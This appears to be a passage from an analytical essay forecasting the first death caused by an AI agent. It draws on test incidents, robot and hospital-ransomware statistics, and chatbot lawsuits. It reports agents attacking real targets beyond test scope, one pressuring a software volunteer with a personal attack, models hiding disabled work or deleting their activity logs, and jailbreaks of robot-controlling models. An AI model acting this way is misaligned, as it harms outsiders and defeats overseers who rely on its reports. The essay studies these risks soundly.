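The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, had a similar incident later that month. According to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*, AISI ran a hacking evaluation 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real targets. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol took two, and the other five models took none. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code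 into a public software project, but a human reviewer rejected it. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

Ten runs in 122 is about 1 in 12. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own hacking evaluations and found three break-ins at real organisations. That is about 1 in 47,000, a rate almost 4,000 times lower.

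Much of the gap probably arises because AISI gave every agent internet access, while Anthropic's agents could reach the internet only when somebody had set up the test environment wrongly. Anthropic's lower figure therefore includes many runs in which an agent could not have attacked anyone outside. AISI also counted failed attempts, whereas Anthropic's three cases were successful break-ins. AISI's ten runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left behind account details that later agents used.

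Both figures come from hacking tasks for which AISI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so neither is a rate for ordinary agents. AISI says this combination doesn't reflect how the public gets access to such models. The AI companies could produce a better estimate by counting the unsanctioned actions in records of ordinary use and dividing by the number of tasks. AISI has begun a similar search of about 40,000 transcripts from earlier tests.

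Only scattered cases are known outside tests. Besides the gym class, Lynch and colleagues mention a volunteer who rejected an agent's contribution to a software project. The agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. Nobody knows how many similar cases went unreported, or how many tasks agents completed without trouble in the meantime.

None of these accounts describes a physical injury. This is only weak evidence about the later steps, because the targets were mostly computer networks and software projects with no obvious connection to anyone's physical safety. Even if AISI's 19 actions had been independent and typical of what agents do, the absence of injuries would be consistent with an injury rate of up to about 15 percent.

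### How the multiplication goes wrong

Treating the rate from a test as the rate in ordinary use usually makes a forecast far too high. Replacing the 1 in 100,000 in the invented example with AISI's 1 in 12 gives more than 800 deaths a year. Some of those deaths might go unrecognized, but hardly all of them, so at least one of the numbers must be badly wrong. Overlooking a safeguard also makes the forecast too high.

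Long chains of guessed probabilities tend to err in the other direction. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him an even chance of surviving each one, and arrived at about 2 percent. Trump won the nomination. One surprising result doesn't prove a forecast was bad, but these stages were not independent. A candidate who has survived four is probably stronger than he first looked, so his chance at the fifth should be higher. Likewise, if a clerk has already overlooked an agent's deletion, it probably looks like a normal change, and the next person will probably overlook it too.

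Extra steps also lower the final estimate when forecasters underestimate high probabilities. If each of ten steps has a 90 percent chance, the whole chain has a 35 percent chance. A forecaster who guesses 70 percent for each step gets less than 3 percent.

Uncertainty about small probabilities has a similar effect. In the invented example, suppose each of the four probabilities is equally likely to be ten times higher or ten times lower than its given figure, independently of the others. (The higher value of *u* would be 100 percent, meaning no safeguard works.) The original figures give a 9.5 percent chance of a death in the coming year. Averaging over all 16 combinations gives about 35 percent, because a death is almost certain in the 5 where at least three of the probabilities are high.

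The record so far limits this effect. If agents had done 10 billion tasks in the previous year without killing anyone, those five combinations would be very unlikely, and the chance of a death in the coming year would fall to about 5 percent. A forecaster who estimates the steps one by one should therefore check the result against the number of years or tasks that have passed without a death.

The third mistake concerns safeguards. Suppose a hospital has two checks on its AI agents, a clerk and a monitoring program, and each misses 1 dangerous action in 100. If their failures are independent, only 1 dangerous action in 10,000 gets past both.

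Now suppose that 5 percent of each check's failures have a cause that makes both fail together. A shared failure then happens in 0.05 × 0.01 of cases, or 1 in 2,000. The remaining failures, 0.95 × 0.01 for each check, still coincide by chance. If *p* is the failure rate of each check and *β* is the share of failures with a common cause, the chance that both fail is

*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)² = 0.0005 + 0.00009 ≈ 0.00059

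That is about 1 in 1,700, or six times the risk with independent checks, even though 95 percent of each check's failures are still unrelated to the other's. Adding a third check of the same quality would lower the risk only to about 1 in 2,000 if the common cause also disabled it, whereas three independent checks would all fail only once in a million times.

Several safeguards on an agent can easily fail from a common cause. If the clerk and the monitoring program both rely on the agent's report of what it did, one misleading report can defeat both. In the simulation by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro reported a successful run without mentioning that it had disabled part of the work. The agents in the Hugging Face incident found ways to alter or delete the records of their own activity, according to TechCentral.ie. Two monitoring programs built on the same model may also miss the same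 problems.

Even Anthropic's contrived scenario is realistic in this respect. The server room's cooling, emergency exhaust and door all failed within 23 seconds, while the backup cooling was out of service for maintenance. This combination would be too unlikely to worry about if every failure were independent, but a single electrical fault could plausibly cause three of them at once.

### Why an accident may come first

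The trapped-executive scenario requires a model that identifies a person as an obstacle and decides to let him die. An agent can also kill someone without reasoning about harm, by deleting the wrong record or shutting down a system without checking what depends on it. Neither the agent nor its developer or user would have intended harm.

Such mistakes don't require a rare conflict between an agent and a particular person, so they can happen in any task where the agent has enough authority. They are also harder to prevent by teaching models to refuse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 can refuse to cancel an emergency call because the danger to Johnson is obvious, but an entry on a surgical list looks much like one on any other list.

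False beliefs also played a large part in the real incidents. Mythos 5 mistook two unconnected software developers for legitimate targets of the AISI test. In one of Anthropic's three cases, the same model noted that it was on the live internet and that its actions would be a real attack, then reasoned its way back to believing that everything was simulated. An agent that wrongly believes it is in a simulation could hurt people even though its written reasoning shows no intent to.

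It is unclear how far these beliefs explain the behaviour. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the AISI incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. It may therefore be hard to tell an accident from a deliberate act, which would make a forecast question that requires intent difficult to resolve.

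Deliberate harm is harder to stop than a mistake because the agent may hide what it is doing and try again after somebody corrects it. An agent that has made a mistake usually does neither. Mistakes could still be the likelier cause of the first death if they are common enough. Suppose agents make dangerous mistakes 1,000 times as often as they deliberately do something dangerous, but each mistake is 50 times less likely to get past the safeguards. If the two are otherwise equally deadly, mistakes will cause 20 times as many deaths, and the chance that the first death comes from a mistake is 20/21, or about 95 percent. These numbers are invented too, but deliberate harm would have to be much more common or much harder to stop than in this example to be the likelier cause of the first death.

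A death doesn't count as agent-caused if the agent was doing an authorised job badly, for example by misreading a patient's weight when setting a drug dose. Such mistakes are probably more common than unauthorised actions, because agents spend most of their time doing what people asked. A question that counts any death from an agent's error could therefore resolve years before one that requires an unauthorised action.

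## Physical access through vehicles, robots and infrastructure

An AI agent has no body, so it can kill someone only through a machine, a system that people's lives depend on, or another person. In the formula *D* = *E* × *a* × *r* × *u* × *k*, the lack of a body mainly lowers *r*, the chance that a harmful, unsanctioned action reaches something physical. This chance is practically zero for an agent that edits a marketing firm's spreadsheets and close to 1 for one that steers a forklift.

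Machines also differ in how easily people can stop them (*u*) and how badly they injure people (*k*). The product *r* × *u* × *k* is the chance that a harmful action kills someone. It was one in a million in the invented example, but the real figure depends on the route.

Cars are among the most dangerous machines that civilians let software control. A two-tonne car at 30 miles per hour carries about 180,000 joules of energy, roughly 2,500 times as much as a 35-kilogram humanoid robot walking at 2 metres per second. To kill someone with a car, an AI system normally has to control the steering and brakes. Waymo's driving software does, but an agent that orders a taxi can only choose the destination, and the car still brakes for pedestrians. An agent that manages a whole fleet could do more harm, for example by sending cars down a closed road where people are working. But few agents are likely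 to have that authority yet, so adding driverless taxis will hasten the first death for which a taxi is at fault much more than the first death caused by an agent.

### Factory robots behind fences

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026) counted 5 million industrial robots in the world's factories in 2025, 9 percent more than the year before. At that rate, the number would double about every eight years. Around 2 million of the robots are in China, according to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). Many industrial robots are strong enough to kill, so factories have traditionally kept them in cages or fenced cells.

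Robots still kill people at work, mostly when people enter the robot's work area. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) identified 41 deaths in 26 years by searching a national census of deaths at work for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "exoskeleton", then checking that each case involved a robot. In 34 cases the robot was fixed in place, and in 32 of the 41 it struck the victim while moving under its own power. At least 24 people died during maintenance, often while clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. One man was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it restarted and crushed him.

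*Occupational Fatality* (1985), a report by US health authorities on a worker killed by a robot in 1984, noted that the barrier around the robot was probably less effective against deliberate entry than against accidental entry. The report also called this the first documented robot death in the United States, but a robot had killed Robert Williams at Ford five years earlier. Federal safety researchers had apparently missed his death, even though it had already led to a jury verdict.

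Deaths in Layne's study stayed roughly level, at seven to nine in each five- or six-year period, while the number of robots that factories worldwide installed each year rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. The risk per robot therefore almost certainly fell. In the last five years of the study, nine people died in the United States, which had very roughly 250,000 industrial robots, or about 7 deaths per million robots per year. If the same rate applied everywhere, the world's 5 million robots would kill about 36 people a year, although factories in other countries may be safer or more dangerous.

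Even the count of 41 is uncertain. Researchers at the same institute, NIOSH, had earlier found at least 61 robot deaths over a shorter period, 1992 to 2015, according to EHS Today. The two counts presumably used different definitions of a robot or different checks. CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety* explains that injury records have no standard code for robots.

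None of these accidents needed AI. To kill someone in the same way, an agent would need to be able to start a robot. Suppose a factory uses an agent to keep a production line running but allows only technicians to restart robots. The agent finds a way to restart a stopped robot, without knowing that a technician is inside the fence. The standard protection is lockout, in which the technician cuts the power and padlocks the switch before going in. Software can't open the padlock, which is also unlikely to fail for the same reason as the agent.

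But lockout works only if people use it, and Layne describes four investigated deaths in which the robot had not been properly shut down. In a factory without agents, a technician who skips the padlock is often safe because nobody restarts the robot. An agent that restarts stopped machines would make the same lapse more dangerous.

### Robots that share space with people

Collaborative robots, which are mostly arms that help with assembly, can work beside people without a fence. International guidance limits the force they may apply to each part of the body. The limit for pressing on a person's chest is about 140 newtons, roughly the weight of a 14-kilogram suitcase. Separate safety functions in the robot's controller typically enforce these limits, so an AI model that chooses the movements can't exceed them unless it also has access to the safety settings.

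Humanoid robots are harder to make safe than arms bolted to the floor because they have to balance. Pressing the emergency button stops a fixed arm, but it can make a humanoid lose power and fall, possibly onto someone nearby. The International Organization for Standardization revised its main safety standard for industrial robots in 2025 and has been working on a separate one for robots that need to balance.

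There are still few humanoid robots, and nobody knows exactly how many. For 2025, the research firm Omdia estimated shipments of about 13,000, according to TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026). Counterpoint Research estimated that companies had installed about 16,000 (Gizmochina, 2026), and the International Data Corporation estimated shipments of about 18,000 (CGTN, 2026). Part of the difference comes from one manufacturer, Unitree. Omdia credited it with 4,200 robots, while the company claimed more than 5,500.

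Counterpoint counted over 22,000 humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1 led by Agibot* (2026). By the end of September the total for the year had passed 38,000, as IT Home's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026) reports. Another firm, Smart Analytics Global, counted about 19,100 in the first half, up from 5,100, according to GDN Online (2026). By either count, shipments have been doubling about every six months.

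Forecasters expect growth to slow. Smart Analytics Global predicts shipments of about 60,000 humanoids in 2026 and half a million by 2030, or growth of about 70 percent a year. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) predicts more than 510,000 by 2030, or growth of nearly 95 percent a year from 2025. Neither firm has much sales history to work from, because hardly anyone bought humanoids before 2025.

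The risk depends on both the number of robots and where they are used. Thousands of strangers, including children, come near a robot in a theme park, compared with a few engineers in a laboratory. According to Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026), over 60 percent of shipments in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, research or the production of training data. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) puts the share for industrial and commercial uses at more than 70 percent. Both figures can be right only if some categories overlap, for example if a robot that dances in a shopping centre counts as both entertainment and commercial.

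In the third quarter, most of the growth came from robots that serve the public in parks, shops and similar places. IT Home expects the manufacturer AgiBot to have about 1,000 robots in the Chimelong theme parks by the end of the year. Most uses in factories and warehouses are still trials. In 2023, Layne described household robots as mainly vacuum cleaners, lawnmowers, pool cleaners and toys. A robot vacuum is too weak to hurt most people except by tripping them. A humanoid in a home, with no trained operator nearby, could fall on a baby or leave a pan on a lit stove.

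Two incidents in September 2026 show how hard it can be to tell who or what controls a humanoid robot. According to Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme* (2026), a Chinese robot kicked its developer during a demonstration and knocked the remote control out of his hand. He dodged a second kick and was unhurt. In a Russian electronics shop, a customer pushed a robot called Syoma, which then walked towards him and made kicking movements until staff stopped it. The video doesn't show whether Syoma's software selected those movements or whether they came from a fixed program, a sensor that reacted to the push, or a person at a remote control. If the customer had died, this uncertainty would have made it hard to resolve a forecast question about deaths caused by AI.

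If humanoids killed people at the rate estimated for American factory robots, the roughly 54,000 that companies have delivered since the start of 2025 would cause about 0.4 deaths a year, giving an almost one in three chance of a first humanoid death within a year. The record is too short to show whether the true rate is higher or lower. By the end of September, customers had had these robots for about 33,000 robot-years. If none had killed anyone, the rule of three would put the upper limit at about 90 deaths per million robots per year, or 13 times the factory rate. Many of the robots have spent most of that time switched off, so this limit may be too low for robots in constant use.

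The first death caused by a humanoid robot would probably not count as agent-caused, because a customer who buys a robot to greet visitors has authorised it to walk among them.

### Language models in control of robots

A death caused by a robot could count as agent-caused if a language model decides what the robot does. Developers usually divide the work between two models. The language model breaks a request into steps, such as going to the kitchen and picking up a cup, and a second model turns each step into motor movements.

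In *Butter-Bench* (2025), Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, connected language models to a robot vacuum with a camera and tested them on the steps of finding a package of butter in an office and bringing it to someone. The best model completed 40 percent of the tasks, while people controlling the same robot averaged 95 percent. The models had the most trouble planning routes with several stages and understanding what the people around them wanted. These scores date from autumn 2025, and newer models may do much better.

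Low scores suggest that the models of the time were poor at carrying out plans that required moving around a building, which made deliberate harm less likely but did not rule out accidents. A heavy robot that misjudges where the stairs are can be more dangerous to someone standing below than a competent one.

In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024), Robey and colleagues tested whether people could make robots do harm. They used a program that automatically rewrites a forbidden request until the model accepts it, and tried it on a language model for self-driving cars, a wheeled robot controlled by GPT-4o, and a commercial robot dog that used GPT-3.5. The requests included hitting pedestrians and blocking an emergency exit, and the program often succeeded on every attempt. A person wanted the robot to do harm in every case, so the results don't measure how often a model would do harm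 without such a request. They show that in 2024 a model's refusals were weak protection against harmful commands to a robot. Force limits and emergency stops would have worked even after the model accepted a harmful request.

Neither experiment shows how often robots take unsanctioned actions. Measuring that would require many hours of observing robots do ordinary work near people, and only the companies that deploy humanoids can collect those data.

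### Weapons

When people put software in a weapon, they deliberately give it the means to kill. An armed drone carries an explosive for that purpose, whereas a factory robot has a fence and a force limit to keep it from injuring anyone. The main barriers to a drone killing someone are its orders, the rules for choosing a target and, in most cases, an operator who has to approve the strike.

In the invented example, 10 billion ordinary tasks a year produced 0.1 expected deaths. Suppose agents also controlled armed drones and took harmful unsanctioned actions just as rarely, in 1 mission out of 100,000. Almost every such action would reach something physical. If operators failed to stop half of them and half of those killed someone, one harmful action in four would be fatal, instead of one in a million. Just 40,000 armed missions a year would then add another 0.1 expected deaths, and the median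 wait for the first agent-caused death would fall from about 6.9 years to 3.5.

If the question is broadened to when AI will first kill a person in any way, the event might already have happened, if weapons count. That depends on what the Kargu-2 did in Libya and on whether software that only suggests targets counts. Tuovinen mentions the Israeli army's use of AI to identify targets, but finds it hard to say how much of the controversy is about the AI and how much is about the number of civilians killed in Gaza.

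Including weapons changes a forecast of agent-caused deaths less than one might expect, because ordinary strikes are authorised. A death would count only if an agent attacked without orders or went after a target outside its orders. Armies would have good reasons to keep such an event secret or call it a malfunction. The weapons route therefore has a very high *k* and a low chance of recognition, and a forecaster who includes it should estimate it separately from the civilian routes.

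### Hospitals under attack

Software can also kill without moving any machine, by stopping something that keeps people alive. The best evidence comes from ransomware, which locks an organisation's computers until the organisation pays. People carried out all the attacks described here, and AI agents had no known part in them.

McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, in *Hacked to Pieces?*, compiled a list of ransomware attacks on American health care providers from 2016 to 2021. They found 74 attacks that affected 163 hospitals, and linked them to records from Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65. In the first week of an attack, the hospitals treated 17 to 25 percent fewer patients. Income from scans and other imaging fell by 44 percent.

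To measure the effect on deaths, McGlave and colleagues looked at patients who were already in hospital when the attack began, because the attack couldn't have affected where they went or whether they were admitted. But these patients were sicker on average than those who had recently gone home, since people with long stays are more likely to be in hospital on any given day. The researchers therefore compared the two groups at the attacked hospitals, did the same at unattacked hospitals elsewhere in the state, and took the difference between the results.

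In an early draft of a study of ransomware attacks on hospitals, the share of patients who died in hospital rose by 0.77 percentage points, or about 21 percent. If the attacks had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 7 percent of the time, so the evidence was suggestive but not strong. When the comparison group was hospitals attacked later, the increase was 1.2 points, or 36 percent. For the 31 most disruptive attacks, it was 1.3 to 1.9 points. The version published in 2026 gives an increase of 34 to 38 percent, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026).

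The draft found no increase in deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital. The attacks may have brought forward deaths that would have happened a few weeks later. Those deaths would still count as caused by the attacks. Or some patients may have stayed in hospital longer and died there instead of at home, in which case the attacks caused no extra deaths among them. The data could also be too noisy to show a real effect over 30 days.

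*Ransomware increases hospital deaths significantly*, a post on the security company blog ThreatDown, quotes an earlier estimate that ransomware attacks on hospitals killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. That range looks too narrow, given how uncertain the draft's main result was, and it leaves out everyone with other insurance. Neprash told Connecticut Public (2023) that dying in hospital was still "a really unlikely event", even though an attack made it more likely.

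Nobody can say which patients died because of an attack. If an attack raises the risk of death by 36 percent, there is only about a 26 percent chance that it caused a given death at the hospital.

Investigators did link one death to a ransomware attack in London. In June 2024 the Qilin group attacked Synnovis, a company that runs laboratories for the National Health Service, and disrupted blood tests across south-east London. Two hospital trusts cancelled more than 10,000 appointments. According to the BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death* (2025), King's College Hospital later confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the attack. Its investigation found that a long wait for a blood test was one of several contributing factors. This doesn't establish that the patient would have lived with a faster test, and the trust didn't publish enough detail for others to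 judge.

The same article cites a count of nearly 600 incidents linked to the attack. Patient care suffered in 170 of these, including one case of severe harm and 14 of moderate harm. The death became public only the following year, so a forecast question with a deadline at the end of 2024 could have been resolved incorrectly.

### What ransomware implies for agents

Ransomware attacks are of little use for estimating how often an agent would disable a hospital, but they do help to estimate the chance that someone would die if one did. Dividing 42 to 67 deaths by 74 attacks gives about 0.6 to 0.9 deaths per attack among Medicare patients. If the deaths were spread evenly across attacks, an attack would have a 43 to 60 percent chance of killing at least one Medicare patient. Larger attacks probably caused more of the deaths, so the chance for a typical attack is lower, but still far above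 the 1 in 100 assumed for *k* in the invented example.

If agents caused a comparable outage at an American hospital once every ten years, the chance of a death from this route alone would be about 4 to 6 percent a year, and the median date for the first death would be 12 to 16 years away. With one outage a year, the median date would be little more than a year away. The forecast depends mainly on how often agents cause such outages, and no agent is known to have caused one yet.

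The break-ins of July 2026 are only a partial guide, because in the largest case the agents copied code and left the organisation running. Copying a hospital's files wouldn't stop its scanners. Ransomware gangs disable systems to pressure victims into paying, but an agent that breaks in to get information or access has no need to do so. It is more likely to cause an outage by mistake, such as by deleting a database it has misidentified as a copy. An agent that works for the hospital could make the same mistake without breaking in.

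Hospitals rely mostly on people when their computers fail. Staff write on paper, ambulances go elsewhere and doctors make decisions without scans. This works well enough that patient numbers recovered within two to three weeks, and McGlave and colleagues found no increase in deaths at neighbouring hospitals that took in the extra patients. Industrial plants often have physical fallbacks as well. A relief valve on a boiler opens when the pressure gets too high, regardless of the control software's commands, so even an agent with full control of that software would find it hard to burst the boiler. A hospital has no equivalent of the valve to protect against an agent that disables its records.

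### Is physical access the main constraint?

Companies are selling AI agents the physical access they lack, which weakens one argument for expecting a late first death. The argument is that agents without this access mostly damage files or annoy customers, even if they misbehave often. The incidents so far fit this, with no reported injuries. But humanoid robot shipments nearly quadrupled in a year, and China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 directs AI research towards physical uses.

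Both sides have a point, but the first is describing how large the hazard is today and the second how it will change. If part of the hazard comes from machines and doubles every year, that part soon makes up most of it, even if it starts out small.

Suppose the hazard of an agent-caused death is 1 percent a year. Part of it comes from machines that agents can control, and the rest from other routes that don't change. If *m* is the machines' part and *c* the constant part, and the number of machines doubles every year with the same risk per machine, the median date *T* is the solution of

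*cT* + (*m*/ln 2)(2ᵀ − 1) = ln 2

With no growth, the median is 69 years away. The table shows how far growth in the number of machines would bring it forward.

| Machines' share of today's hazard | Number of machines doubles every year | Doubles for four years, then stays level |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 6.5 years | 11 years |
| A tenth | 8.7 years | 29 years |

If the doubling continues, the estimate is about the same whether machines account for half of today's hazard or a tenth. If the doubling stops after four years, roughly as far ahead as the published shipment forecasts go, the two estimates differ by 18 years. Continued doubling is also a demanding assumption, because the number of machines would have to grow more than 400-fold over 8.7 years. That would turn today's 54,000 humanoids into about 23 million, over four times the number of industrial robots now in use.

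Shipments of machines are also a poor measure of *m*. Most industrial robots run fixed programs, and many humanoids follow a script or a remote operator, so an agent can't make them do anything else. But a factory could connect an agent to a thousand old robots in an afternoon without buying a new one. *m* depends on how many machines an agent can start or steer while people are within reach. There are no published figures for that number, and it could be growing much faster or much more slowly than shipments.

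The risk per machine may also fall if manufacturers learn from accidents, as American factories seem to have done with their caged robots. But those factories had decades to learn, while the number of robots grew slowly and the machines stayed in one place. Humanoids have gone from laboratories to theme parks in about two years. Safety practices for fenced robot arms, such as cutting the power before anyone goes near, are also hard to apply to a robot that falls over when it is switched off.

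## Physical access through people

A system that only produces text can still affect a human body through a person who believes it or does what it suggests, which is a large exception to the argument from physical access. In these cases, the chance that a harmful output has a physical effect depends on how readily people act on what they read, even if there are few robots. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week, so exposure is widespread.

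A chatbot can cause a death by giving harmful advice that someone follows, by strengthening a delusion that leads to violence, or by encouraging someone to harm themselves. The best-known recent cases are all in litigation, so many of the details are the families' allegations.

### Harmful advice

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, took lamotrigine for her epilepsy. In November 2025 Amazon told her it was laying her off, and she worried that the drug was affecting her speech and would hurt her chances of finding another job. She took her last dose on about 10 February 2026 and died two days later. The medical examiner recorded the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, according to the complaint described in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*.

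Her parents sued OpenAI in October 2026. They allege that ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, planned her withdrawal from the drug over about 25 days, advised her to hide the plan from her doctors and explained away symptoms that may have been seizures. The New York Times reviewed more than 270,000 messages from her conversations and found that she expressed concern about the plan at least 158 times, according to Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o’s alleged role in woman’s death* (2026).

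OpenAI had not yet answered in court when IBTimes UK covered the case. According to EURweb's *OpenAI Sued After Seattle Woman With Epilepsy Dies Following ChatGPT Medication Advice*, its spokesman told reporters that Wan had used an older version of ChatGPT that is no longer available, and that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care. The company withdrew GPT-4o from its consumer app the day after Wan died.

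ChatGPT caused her death only if she died because she stopped the drug and she stopped because of ChatGPT. Neither is certain. About one in 1,000 adults with epilepsy dies suddenly in this way each year, according to Bored Panda's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes*, and some of them are taking their medication. If stopping the drug tripled her risk, the formula for statistical causation gives a two in three chance that stopping it caused her death. If there was also an even chance that she would have stopped without ChatGPT, the chance that ChatGPT caused her death would be one in three.

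According to Comic Sands, her parents' lawyers claim she would still be alive if ChatGPT had told her that it was unqualified and that she should consult her doctors. But Bored Panda reports that ChatGPT at first recommended talking to her doctor. The lawyers therefore need to show that she would have listened if it had kept recommending this and had refused to help with the plan.

They also say that OpenAI's rules for its models don't let users override a refusal to reproduce copyrighted text, but give less weight to the guidance against medical advice. If that is right, it suggests that OpenAI could have blocked the advice, but it doesn't help establish whether the advice killed her.

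### Reinforced delusions

Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former tech worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut in August 2025, according to the police account in Fortune (2025). Adams's heirs sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT intensified Soelberg's paranoia and helped direct it at her. Soelberg's estate sued separately, claiming that ChatGPT assured him he was not crazy and convinced him that his mother was trying to kill him.

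Soelberg's estate uses the language of the but-for test in its complaint, alleging that the deaths would not have occurred "but for" his relationship with ChatGPT, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. This is hard to prove because people had paranoid delusions about their relatives long before chatbots existed, and the complaint also mentions a divorce and a struggle with alcohol. To show that ChatGPT made the difference, the lawyers would need evidence of how Soelberg's beliefs changed over time, and the chat logs may provide some.

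Adams's death differs from the suicides because she did not choose to die. Her son's choice came between the text and her death. If he really believed that she was trying to kill him, his choice was hardly an informed one, so it might not break the causal connection under Hart and Honoré's principle. A definition that excludes suicides could therefore still include Adams's death.

### Encouragement of self-harm

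Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida with no documented history of mental health problems, killed himself in 2025 after two months of intense conversations with Google's chatbot Gemini. According to The Decoder's account of his father's lawsuit, Gemini called Gavalas its husband and sent him on missions to obtain a robot body for it. When the missions failed, it allegedly persuaded him that he could join it as a digital being by ending his life.

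Google responds that Gemini made clear it was an AI and repeatedly referred him to crisis hotlines. Both accounts could be true, since a long conversation can include a hotline number and, hours later, encouragement to die. If so, a court would have to decide which of the two influenced him.

On one of the alleged missions, Gavalas went armed to a storage facility near Miami's airport, at a real address that Gemini had supplied. The lawsuit also claims that Gemini reinforced his fear that federal agents were watching him. If he had mistaken a guard there for an agent, the first person to die in this case could have been the guard.

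### What the courts have decided

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have found that a chatbot caused a death. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published on 1 December, treats OpenAI's legal responsibility as an open question. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article in a University of Minnesota law journal, predicts that the negligence and wrongful death claims will probably be decided on causation and depend heavily on the facts of each case.

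The first major ruling came in Garcia v. Character Technologies, in which Megan Garcia sued Google and the company behind the Character.AI chatbot app over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead, including the one for wrongful death, but dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). The judge also accepted that the app can count as a product in a liability claim, as Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* (2025) reports. This helps families because a company can be liable for a defective product even if it wasn't careless.

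At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks only whether they could justify a verdict. The ruling therefore allowed Garcia to try to prove causation but did not find that she had proved it. The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, so no jury will decide causation in her case.

In Raine v. OpenAI, which is still pending, the parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide in April 2025. OpenAI denies responsibility. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, it argued in court that, if anything can be called a cause, Adam's own "misuse" or unauthorised use of ChatGPT caused or contributed to the harm "in whole or in part". OpenAI's argument is about a later human choice, and the words "in part" allow for more than one cause.

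In January 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated 13 cases against OpenAI, including Raine's and the one over the deaths of Soelberg and Adams, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). Coordination lets one judge handle the evidence and legal questions that the cases share, but it isn't a ruling on whether any of the claims are true.

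The ruling that deals most directly with causation came in the federal case brought by Soelberg's estate. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss or pause the case because it overlapped with the state case. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused, without deciding whether ChatGPT caused either death. He reasoned that the state case might not settle the federal one, because whether ChatGPT caused Adams's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused Soelberg's suicide.

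Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, four months after Florida did, and private plaintiffs filed four more cases in San Francisco the same day (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states mainly allege that OpenAI misled the public about how safe its products were, which they could probably establish without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

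OpenAI could also win cases without disproving causation. Victims' families and survivors have sued it over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In suits over a mass shooting in Canada, it argues that courts should not hold it to the standard of a psychotherapist who learns of a credible threat (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). A court could accept these defences without deciding whether the conversations with ChatGPT made any difference. If a forecast question relies on verdicts, its answer about causation may therefore be wrong in either direction.

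### Deaths expected by coincidence

Chatbots have so many users that thousands of them would die by suicide every year even if chatbots had no influence on anyone. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was about 1.2 million people a week. The percentage is a rough estimate because such conversations are rare, and small changes in how OpenAI detects them can change it a lot.

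Worldwide, about 9 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year. At the same rate, about 72,000 ChatGPT users would die by suicide each year, or almost 1,400 a week, even if ChatGPT caused none of the deaths.

Most of these people would not have discussed their plans with ChatGPT. Let *s* be the share of users who show signs of planning in a given week, and let *R* be their risk of suicide that week divided by the risk of other users. The share of deaths that come from this group is then

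*sR*/(*sR* + 1 − *s*)

With *s* at 0.15 percent and 72,000 deaths in total, the expected number of deaths among people who had shown such signs in the same week is as follows:

| Risk compared with other users (*R*) | Expected deaths a year with no causal effect |
|---|---|
| The same | 110 |
| 10 times | 1,100 |
| 100 times | 9,400 |

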